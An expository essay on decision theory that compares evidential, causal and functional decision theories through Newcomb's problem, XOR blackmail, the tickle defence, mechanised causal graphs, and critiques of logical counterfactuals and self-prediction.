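The same defence changes EDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem, even with an opaque box. In the small model of disposition, forecast and act, the forecast matches the agent's disposition with probability 0.95. Suppose she knows by introspection that she is disposed to take one box. The probability that the forecast is "one box" is then 0.95 whichever act she takes, so

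V(one-boxing) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.95 × 1,001,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 951,000

She should take both boxes. If she knows that she is disposed to take both, she can expect $50,000 from taking one box and $51,000 from taking both, so she should again take both.

If an agent reliably follows EDT and can see her own disposition, she will take both boxes, so it is hard to see how she could have been disposed to take one. A Predictor that understood this would probably have left the opaque box empty. An evidential theorist who accepts the tickle defence therefore avoids the smoking lesion objection but gives up the million in Newcomb's problem.

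She needs to know herself extremely well before this happens. Let h be her probability that she has the one-boxing disposition, before she takes her act into account. In the model, people act in character 90% of the time, so unless h is exactly 0 or 1, her act is still evidence about her disposition, and therefore about the forecast.

| Her probability h of a one-boxing disposition | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) | EDT recommends |
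|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $860,000 | $141,000 | One box |
| 0.9 | $939,024 | $501,000 | One box |
| 0.99 | $948,991 | $876,000 | One box |
| 0.999 | $949,900 | $942,964 | One box |
| 0.9999 | $949,990 | $950,191 | Both boxes |
| 1 | $950,000 | $951,000 | Both boxes |

She switches only when she is about 99.99% sure, because the million is a thousand times the smaller prize and even slight evidence about the opaque box outweighs $1,000. In the kitten case, the illness costs only ten times what the petting is worth, so by the same calculation EDT would recommend petting once she is about 97% sure whether she is infected. The defence is therefore much more plausible for the lesion case, where EDT's defenders want it to succeed, than for Newcomb's problem, where many of them would like to keep one-boxing.

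David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence shows a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational, who may not know how strong their desires are or may act on something other than their beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, because its followers must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that it is fair to compare the best version of each theory. This is a reasonable way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help someone who is 99% sure of her disposition and wants to know how many boxes to take.

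### Whether deliberation supplies the self-knowledge

Huttegger argues that the agent can acquire the self-knowledge by deliberating, and that EDT and CDT then agree about Newcomb's problem more often than people had thought.

Start with the gap between her probability that the box is full given one-boxing and her probability that it is full given two-boxing. With the usual prizes,

V(one-boxing) − V(two-boxing) = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

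so EDT recommends one box as long as the gap is larger than 0.001. Under Skyrms's rule that she grows more confident of whichever act looks better, she almost always ends up certain that she will take one box if the gap never changes.

Eells and Jeffrey thought the gap would close, because an agent who knows what she is about to do learns nothing from doing it. Skyrms represented this by letting the gap shrink to zero as she approaches certainty about either act, but found that she can stop short of certainty. Suppose the gap is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided, and is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is her probability of taking both boxes. She leans further towards one box until she is about 99.97% sure of taking it. At that point the gap has fallen to 0.001 and the two acts look equally good, so she stops. If she became any surer, two-boxing would look better and she would drift back.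 Skyrms described her as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she was more than 99.97% sure of it at the start.

Eells responded by giving the agent an urge to reach a decision, which would push her out of this state. Huttegger objects that such an urge isn't part of EDT, so an agent who has one is following a new theory.

Huttegger's model keeps Skyrms's rule for which act the agent becomes more confident she will choose, but it lets the gap shrink as she learns about her own beliefs and desires, however undecided she still is. She may lean towards one box at first. She doesn't stop deliberating when the two acts look equally good, because there may be more to find out as long as her act is still evidence about the box. The gap therefore keeps shrinking until it falls below 0.001, which would take ten halvings from 0.8. Two-boxing then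 looks better, and she becomes certain that she will take both boxes. The argument doesn't depend on the exact speed of these changes, so it covers a large class of models.

Huttegger assumes that the agent expects the gap to close by the end of her deliberation, and that it doesn't reopen once closed. These assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. The model shows that they are enough for two-boxing, which Skyrms's result had put in doubt, but it can't show that deliberation actually closes the gap. Huttegger acknowledges that it sometimes won't. Deliberation can repeat itself without producing information, and the agent may believe that the Predictor knows things about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection. Someone facing Neal's Predictor, which might use gene variants or brain volume, could easily believe that.

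According to Huttegger, an agent in this position doesn't expect to act with "integrity", which means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses, because she thinks something else is also influencing her. This is uncomfortable for a follower of CDT as well. She takes both boxes but must suspect that her reasons don't fully explain her choice, and Huttegger suggests she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

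EDT can recommend taking both boxes before the gap closes completely, and how far it must close depends on the prizes. If the large prize were $10,000, EDT would recommend both boxes once the gap fell below 0.1, and ordinary reflection might narrow it that far. With a million dollars at stake, an evidential agent will still take one box if she has even a very small remaining doubt about herself.

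### XOR blackmail

The forum post *Is EDT correct?* asks whether EDT ever gives wrong advice once we take the tickle defence into account. A case called XOR blackmail, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents as a decisive counterexample, is a good test. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy Predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: she has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains this rule. The Predictor did not cause any termites. In the online entry *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail because people don't normally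 use the word that way.

The letter arrives. If she pays, the letter can be true only if she has no termites, so paying is worth −$1,000. If she refuses, the letter can be true only if she has termites, so refusing is worth −$1,000,000. She should therefore pay under EDT but refuse under CDT, because paying can't change whether she has termites and costs her another $1,000.

To see what paying achieves, suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and that the rate is the same whether the owner would pay or refuse.

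| | Would pay on getting the letter | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (1%) | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites (99%) | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

People whose decision procedure leads them to pay have termites just as often as everyone else, but they lose $990 more on average. Their willingness to pay only changes who gets letters. The letters go to those with sound houses, who then pay $1,000.

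An evidential theorist can reply that the homeowner should compare herself with other people who have received the letter, because she knows she has received it and a rational agent uses all her evidence. Out of 10,000 people who would pay, 9,900 receive the letter and lose $1,000 each. Out of 10,000 who would refuse, only 100 receive it, but they lose $1,000,000 each. This reasoning is consistent with EDT's other recommendations. But the people who pay look better off in this comparison only because the Predictor doesn't send the letter to would-be payers who have termites.

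She could also say that a decision procedure that loses money can still produce rational acts. Schwarz notes that decision theorists generally accept that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In one example, a man with a secret does best to pay a blackmailer once she has threatened him. Because the blackmailer knows this, she has reason to threaten him. He would be better off if he were someone who irrationally refused. On this view, being rational costs $990 when a Predictor is choosing whom to write to.

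This reply is awkward for anyone who also defends one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that average returns show little, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better than the other. An evidential theorist can use this point to dismiss the $990, but then she can't rely on the average winnings of one-boxers either.

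The tickle defence is a different way to argue that EDT recommends refusing. If the homeowner already knows that she is disposed to pay, she can infer from the letter that she has no termites, so she can keep her $1,000. If she knows that she is disposed to refuse, she can infer that she has them, and paying won't help. But again she has to know herself very well. Suppose that half of all homeowners are disposed to pay, that the Predictor reads dispositions perfectly, and that people act in character 90% of the time, so the letter is occasionally false. Receiving it makes her 99% sure that she is disposed to pay. Even so, her chance of having termites is 8.3% if she refuses and 0.1% if she pays. Refusing costs her about $83,300 on average and paying about $2,100, so EDT still recommends paying. She would have to be about 99.99% sure of her disposition for EDT to recommend refusing.

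### Conditioning on an act or on a policy

A homeowner who follows EDT can foresee this before any letter arrives. At that stage she would spend up to $990 on a contract that stopped her from ever paying, since signing it is no evidence about termites. Once she has the letter, she would pay much more than that to get out of the contract. Her answer changes because she first evaluates a policy for responding to letters, and later a single act.

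Everitt and colleagues found that EDT has two natural extensions to agents who act, observe something and then act again. They differ in what the agent treats as evidence about her next observation. In the action-conditional form it is only her next act:

V = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(next step)]

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is her next act, e is an observation she might make after it, and u(e) is the value of that observation. The policy-conditional form replaces the probability with P(e | h, a, π), where π is what her policy prescribes for all later steps. In this form, what she would do tomorrow is evidence about what she will see today. Both forms allow only plans that she would still want to carry out at each later step. CDT has a single extension, because fixing her later acts by intervention gives her no evidence about what she will observe before them.

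| Problem | EDT, next act only | EDT, whole policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| She can first buy a $300,000 contract that fines her $2,000 for two-boxing | Doesn't buy, one box | Doesn't buy, one box | Buys before the forecast, one box |
| She can first look into the box | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
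| The kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| The kitten, with a doctor available first | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

The two forms of EDT disagree only in the last row, where the agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite. If she stays at home, she may meet a kitten, and both forms tell her not to pet it. The action-conditional agent doesn't treat not petting as a sign of good health until she meets a kitten. She values staying at home at −4.3, so she goes to the doctor. The policy-conditional agent treats not petting as a sign of good health from the start. She values staying at home at −3.5, so she stays there.

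These figures depend on a meaningless second choice that the agent makes even when no kitten appears. The model gives each option a probability of one half. Without that choice, staying at home is worth about −5.1 in the policy-conditional form, and both agents should see the doctor. The idea still works if we treat "would leave a kitten alone" as a trait that she has whether or not she meets one. The trait lowers her probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.2, so she expects to lose only 2 by staying at home. The result therefore depends on whether a policy is a fact about the agent or only a summary of the acts she performs.

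The homeowner still pays if she conditions on her policy, because she has only one decision left when she reads the letter, and the two forms of EDT always agree about the last decision.

The option of looking into the box shows why. The plan of looking and then taking one box whatever she sees is worth $990,000 in the policy-conditional form, the same as not looking, but only $500,000 in the action-conditional form. Even the policy-conditional agent can't adopt this plan, because once she has seen the contents, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. To carry it out, she would have to keep treating her act as a sign of the forecast after seeing what the forecast was.

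## The logical view: the forecast and the act come from one procedure

An agent who follows a logical decision theory can carry out that plan. She looks into the box, sees the million and takes only that box, although she knows she could also take the other $1,000. She does this because the Predictor had to work out what her decision procedure would output on seeing a full box, and she is now running that procedure. She chooses its output as if she were also choosing for the Predictor's model of her.

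The idea is simplest in a case without a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the prizes of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. A follower of CDT defects because nothing she does affects the other room. Her twin does the same, so they get $1,000 each. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. She would rather both cooperate than both defect, so she cooperates.

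### One function, computed twice

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the Predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336, although neither influences the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. The systems don't need a common history, so this would be true even if aliens had built one of the calculators. But a coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, is not enough, because if one owner had bought a green calculator instead, the other calculator would still be pink.

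Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of this relation. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one. The dependence can also be partial. The forecast still depends on the agent's procedure, but less closely, if the Predictor's model of her is rough or she sometimes acts at random.

CDT and FDT differ in which variable the agent imagines changing. Both formulas below use Judea Pearl's *do* operator, which sets a variable to a value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves everything else unchanged. V is the value of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed.

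CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT: choose the output a that maximises E(V | do(F(x) = a))

F(x) is the output of her decision procedure when it receives x. (Yudkowsky and Soares write it as FDT(P, G, x), because the output also depends on her probabilities P and a graph G of what depends on what.) Under CDT, she updates her beliefs on x and then sets her act. Under FDT, x only determines which output she sets.

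With an opaque box, when an FDT agent supposes a different output for her decision procedure, what the Predictor's model of her will probably produce changes too. Each act therefore has the same expected value as under EDT, and she takes one box. FDT differs from EDT when no one is modelling the agent. In the kitten case, the parasite doesn't compute her decision procedure, so her chance of infection stays at 50% whatever output she supposes, and she pets the kitten, as she would under CDT.

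Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the Predictor case and the parasite case differ even by causal standards. Before the Predictor makes its forecast, a follower of CDT would sign a contract binding her to take one box, because signing makes the million more likely. She would refuse a contract binding her never to pet kittens, because it would do nothing for her health.

A follower of FDT knows she will take one box, so she is nearly certain the million is there. One objection is that she might as well take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she is nearly certain only because her procedure produces one-boxing. To imagine two-boxing, she has to imagine her procedure producing it, and then the Predictor would have forecast it. She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time.

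They also reject the argument that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains. They think holding the forecast fixed while changing the output is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal theorists imagine anything like this. When causal theorists consider what would happen if the agent took one box, they suppose that her procedure also produced one-boxing and that the Predictor got it wrong, which is possible if the Predictor is fallible.

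### Transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent and the Predictor follows the conditional rule, so it forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million. It is right 99% of the time, and if she finds the box empty she takes both. The agent now sees the million. Under FDT she compares two outputs of her procedure for that observation:

| Output on seeing a full box | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
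|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Sees a full box, gets $1,000,000 | Sees an empty box, gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | Sees an empty box, gets $1,000 | Sees a full box, gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

She takes one box. Strangely, she gives weight to outcomes in which the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full. She doesn't doubt what she sees, but she doesn't use it to rule those outcomes out.

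An agent who sees the $1,000,000 in the box could accept that the forecast depends on her procedure and still rule out the cases where the box is empty. She would then take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Theories in the logical family differ on whether she should rule out those cases. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), the agent chooses the output of her computation, and on the usual reading she first updates on what she has observed. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), she doesn't update. She picks the policy that looks best given her beliefs before she observed anything, and then follows it.

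FDT is updateless. Its formula sets the output for a single observation, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that sets a whole policy. They think the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

To make one-boxing look less odd, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver can't enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safe, paying does her no good, so followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't pay, and the driver leaves them behind. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with the rescue in place of the million. Many people think that she should pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such intuitions can't settle anything because they depend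 too much on how the story is told. However, someone might have a moral reason to keep a promise to the driver but no such reason to leave $1,000 in a box.

The same reasoning leads a follower of FDT to refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. She reasons that whether her procedure produces "pay" on receiving the letter affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. People who would pay lose more on average, so she refuses. A follower of CDT also refuses, but when she imagines paying, she imagines that the letter would still have come, which would mean that an infallible Predictor had made a mistake.

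This reasoning has a harsher consequence in a blackmail case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. A refuser then loses $900 on average, while someone who would pay loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should refuse even after the threat arrives, when the agent knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.0011, they would have her pay, because a refuser would lose $1,100 on average. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the threat has arrived. He admits that neither side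 can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

### The three views on one diagram

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show how the theories differ. In an ordinary causal graph, each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, which stands for the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her decision rule. For Newcomb's problem the graph looks like this, leaving out the mechanism behind the payoff:

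```
DECISION RULE ---------> PREDICTOR'S METHOD
      |                          |
      v                          v
     ACT                      FORECAST
      |                          |
      +--------> PAYOFF <--------+
```

The Predictor responds to the agent's rule, and no arrow runs from her act to the forecast. If the boxes are transparent, she sees the result of the forecast before choosing, so an extra arrow runs from the forecast to her act. If the forecast then depended on her act, the arrows would form a loop, but there is no loop when it depends on her rule instead.

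Each theory corresponds to a different operation on the graph:

- Under EDT, the agent conditions on her act. The act is evidence about her rule, which is evidence about the forecast, so she takes one box. If she can see the forecast, her act tells her nothing more about it, and she takes both.
- Under CDT, she sets her act from outside, which cuts the arrow from her rule to her act. The act then carries no information about the forecast, and she takes both boxes.
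- Under FDT, she sets her rule and doesn't condition on what she sees. The change reaches the payoff through the act and also through the forecast, so she takes one box in both versions.

Whether an agent updates on what she sees is a separate question from whether she conditions on a variable, sets it by a physical cause or sets it by a logical one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore distinguish six theories:

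| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |

They know of no earlier published version of FDT with updating. It is the closest match in the table to timeless decision theory, though it may not be exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind.

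The table weakens the case for adding a logical kind of dependence. An agent who chooses a rule and doesn't update can take one box with transparent boxes without it. If the Predictor examined her, her rule is an ordinary physical cause of the forecast. Among these cases, only the twin separates FDT from updateless CDT, because a physical change to one agent's rule doesn't affect her twin's, while a change in what their shared source code produces would alter both. Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three cases, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. Updateless EDT also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because termites are equally common among people who would pay and people who would refuse.

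### Who ends up richer

The main argument for FDT is that its followers do better. Someone who follows it doesn't need the contract that a follower of CDT would buy before the forecast, because she already acts as the contract would require. She also wouldn't pay, as a follower of EDT would, to avoid looking into the box, because she takes one box whatever she sees. A Predictor that knows this will nearly always show her a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and they think it would be strange if parents should hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

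They also revisit Death in Damascus with a perfect Predictor. Before choosing a city, the agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, so using it gives her a 50% chance of survival. A follower of FDT buys the coin. They argue that a follower of CDT doesn't, because she evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of her choice and so already thinks her chance of survival is at least 50%. Causal theorists dispute this. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests on their behalf that an agent who is indifferent between the cities needs some way to break the tie, and should pay for one that Death can't foresee.

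Nobody expects one theory to win everywhere, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they have no formal definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT follower and punishes everybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT follower is always punished.

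Schwarz objects that this notion of fairness already favours FDT. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what the agent gets depends on the contents of a box she can't influence. She can also measure success by comparing only people who see a full box, among whom those who take both leave with $1,000 more. Schwarz also gives a case without a Predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his position has none and is happier. A reader who defended FDT replied that such cases are impossible if the agents always reason alike. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's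 reasoning to be a reliable but not perfect guide to the son's, which leaves the case possible.

Greene's paper is best known in this debate for claiming that getting rich in one class of problems does not vindicate a theory. Followers of EDT get rich in the original problem, but when the boxes are transparent they take both and end up poor, so their success "does not generalize". Greene is replying to evidential theorists and does not reject the appeal to success, but wants a theory whose followers keep doing well from one problem to the next.

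Greene treats thought experiments as experiments. If the experimenter varies the *act* and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If the experimenter varies the agent's *decision theory* from before the forecast, people whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers are right about the results of different experiments, but prefers the second experiment because it would be odd if rational people did worse than others when all had accurate beliefs, equal abilities and equal luck. A causal theorist can reply that an agent in front of the boxes is choosing an act, and that it's too late for her to choose a theory.

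This method gives FDT only qualified support. Greene mentions FDT as a possible way to repair Christopher Meacham's earlier theory, which tells agents to follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. A causal version of that strategy depends on whether the Predictor has already made its forecast, and an agent with no evidence can hardly estimate that. But Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment. And if the Predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no change to her decision theory can affect the forecast, so Greene's causal experiment no longer favours one-boxing.

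Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, turns a similar test into a formula. The paper represents each problem as a set of equations, with one variable for the agent's decision theory and another for her own model of the world. Sjölander likens the first variable to the decision-rule node in the mechanised graph. A theory's performance is the average payoff if a policy-maker could get everyone in a population to follow it. With Newcomb's prizes, the average payoff under theory d is

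1,000 × P(takes both boxes) + 1,000,000 × P(forecast is "one box")

where both probabilities are those that would hold if everyone followed d. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT then does better if Δ is less than 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.001. The result extends to any theory that always recommends one-boxing, as long as the Predictor treats theories that recommend the same act alike, so FDT would do exactly as well as EDT.

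A follower of EDT switches to two-boxing at the same threshold, but she applies it to how strongly acts and forecasts are correlated. Δ measures how much forecasts would change if people changed how they decide, so a Predictor could have an excellent track record and a Δ of zero.

Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff for her, given everything particular to her, rather than the act with the best average effect across a population. If some people enjoy smoking and others hate it, for example, each should do what suits her. Many causal theorists would say they always meant this, since Lewis's formula uses the agent's own credences and values. Sjölander proves that personal decision theory performs best if agents' models are correct and their choice of theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. The second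 condition fails when the Predictor responds to the theory itself. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows personal decision theory takes both boxes and does no better than one who follows CDT.

### When the Predictor relies on a mere sign

The philosopher William MacAskill asks in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* what happens if the Predictor knows very little about the agent. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the Predictor bases its forecast on nationality. It isn't running the agent's decision procedure or anything like it. On the most natural reading of FDT, her nationality is therefore only a statistical sign, like the parasite, and she should take both boxes. Neal's Predictor also forecasts this way, by sorting people into categories. Most ways of forecasting people's choices are similar, so a theory that seemed to support one-boxing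 would support it only in unusual versions of Newcomb's problem.

According to MacAskill, Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing here. MacAskill thinks this would undermine FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the Predictor works.

Sjölander's test gives some support to Demski's suggestion. If a Scot started following a different decision theory, she would still be Scottish and the Predictor would still fill her box, so she would leave with $1,001,000 if she took both. An English agent would find an empty box either way and would lose $1,000 by taking only that one. So an FDT follower who takes both boxes here could not have gained more by following another theory. But one-boxers in this population still end up richer on average, because most of them are Scots, and the FDT follower has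 to explain why that doesn't matter in the same way two-boxers always have.

The line between a sign and a prediction is also unclear. MacAskill imagines a physical condition that makes people take only the opaque box and also causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, someone checks the agent for the condition, infers that the agent will take only the opaque box and puts the money in. Here FDT presumably recommends one-boxing, though the condition still determines both the agent's act and the contents of the box. There are intermediate cases in which the person who fills the box understands less and less of what the condition means. At some point in this series, a tiny difference in that person's understanding would change what FDT recommends.

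A defender could answer that subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow when they discuss imperfect models. The expected values of the options would then change smoothly, and the recommendation would switch when one overtook the other, as EDT's does when the Predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. But this answer requires a way to measure the degree of dependence, and nobody has supplied one.

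MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the same function as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but a different function if the sign has its usual meaning. The foreign calculator's machinery is the same in either case, so which function it computes seems to depend on how people interpret the display. If so, whether the Predictor ran the agent's procedure, and therefore how many boxes she should take, also depends on interpretation.

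MacAskill notes that on most philosophical accounts of when a physical process performs a given computation, a single process performs very many at once. If some part of the American economy happened to match the agent's procedure, she would have to suppose that a different output would change the economy too. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations are. They assume that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on her procedure, much as CDT assumes that she has a correct causal graph.

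The comparison with CDT is limited, because people know how to discover causes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an experimenter could assign decision rules to people at random and record the outcomes, which would provide what updateless CDT needs. But no one can yet describe, even in principle, an experiment that would show what depends on a *logical* change. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

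### Supposing an output the procedure doesn't give

Even with a complete list of what computes her procedure, the agent still has to suppose that the procedure produces an output it doesn't. If a function produces "one box" for a given input, that is a mathematical fact, and its producing "both boxes" for the same input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that begins with an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*. Schwarz points out that FDT depends on counterpossibles but has no rule for evaluating them.

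Mathematicians sometimes suppose false things, as when they assume there is a largest prime to prove that there isn't one. They accept whatever follows from the assumption, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasoned this way, she could conclude that if her procedure produced two-boxing, the box would be empty, and also that it would hold a million. She needs a way to keep the first conclusion and reject the second.

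Supposing the false output may also make her probabilities incoherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes it, but basic arithmetic may imply that her procedure doesn't give that output. She would then be certain of some premises and deny what follows from them, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT fits a theorem of James Joyce's that derives expected utility maximisation from more basic principles. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent.

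It is also unclear how much else she should imagine changing. If her procedure gave a different output in this problem, it might also give different outputs in others, and she might then choose an act here because of what a different act would gain her in another problem. MacAskill worries that the change could be more drastic, because the laws of nature rely on mathematics and a world in which a sum came out differently might not contain atoms.

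Schwarz wonders why the agent can't suppose something false but possible, such as that she is the kind of person who takes one box in this situation. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar supposition, that she uses a different decision function. They reply that the Predictor modelled the function she actually uses, so to keep the forecast in line with her act, she would have to imagine that it had modelled the other one. They think this brings back the impossible supposition. Their reply seems too quick if the Predictor examined her. If she had been a different kind of person, the Predictor would have found that out, and no mathematical truth would need to change. The reply is stronger for a distant twin, because changing her reasoning would not have changed the twin's.

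They also argue that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. Like them, the agent can manage without a general theory of impossible suppositions, because she only needs to answer narrow questions about how a forecast would differ if her procedure gave another output. People answer such questions well enough when they realise that someone is predicting their behaviour.

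The comparison with the twin prime conjecture works best while the agent is still undecided, when each output is possible as far as she knows. Once she has worked out that her procedure produces one-boxing, supposing that it produces two-boxing means supposing something she knows is false, whereas no one knows whether the conjecture is true. Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT still needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares call its absence their theory's main drawback relative to CDT. In their worked examples, they draw the graph by hand, with an arrow from the agent's procedure to the forecast and none to the lesion. The verdicts follow from those arrows, and there is not yet a way to calculate whether an arrow belongs in the graph.

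## The view that deliberation leaves no room for self-prediction

A follower of functional decision theory may have to suppose that her procedure gives an output she knows it won't give. Some philosophers think she shouldn't know this while she is still deciding. The causal and evidential calculations also often assigned the agent an opinion about her own act, such as 90% confidence that she would take one box. Isaac Levi summed up the opposing view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If he is right, a card that reads "will take one box" can't be evidence about her act until she has made up her mind.

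Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. According to the *weak thesis*, an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of zero or one. According to the *strong thesis*, she gives them no probabilities at all. Richard Jeffrey and many others have accepted some form of the weak thesis. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

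The strong thesis still allows her to have conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the opaque box is full given that she takes only that box. But it also affects her opinions about anything correlated with her act. If E is such an event and A is the act, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent thought the opaque box was 89.2% likely to be full, she could work out that she was (0.892 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or 90%, likely to take only that box. So if she can't assign a probability to her act, she can't assign one to a forecast she hasn't seen either.

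A published forecast is different. Once she has read the card and knows that the Predictor filled the box to match it, she can be certain that the box is full whichever act she chooses. The denominator of the fraction is then zero, so this certainty doesn't require a probability for her act. But on the strong thesis, she can't apply the Predictor's track record to herself. In the small model of disposition, forecast and act, people whose card reads "one box" take one box 86% of the time, and if she accepted that figure for herself, she would have a probability for her act.

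### The betting argument

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent's probabilities for her own acts have no use in her decision, because she chooses the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may". But she could have those probabilities even if they were useless, so Spohn and Levi also tried to show that a deliberating agent can't have them.

They assume that a probability is a betting rate. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if the agent does A. The bet is fair if she is equally willing to buy it and to sell it, and her betting rate is then C/S. For example, if she thinks $90 is a fair price for a bet that pays $200, her probability for A is 0.45. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, Spohn's argument goes like this:

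1. An agent is choosing between A and B. She prefers B, but would switch to A for a gain of more than $4.
2. Someone offers her a bet on A that costs $10 and pays $15. If she buys it and does A, she gains $5, so she should buy the bet and do A.
3. Someone instead offers her a bet that costs $4 and pays $6. The ratio of price to prize is the same, but she could gain only $2, so she should decline the bet and do B.
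4. Whether she accepts a bet on A therefore depends on the possible gain and not on the ratio. She has no betting rate for A, and so no probability for it.

The second step assumes she is certain that she would do A after buying the bet. If she had doubts, she might not risk $10. Rabinowicz points out that the assumption requires her to be certain of her own rationality, which conflicts with the weak thesis if she can work out which act is rational.

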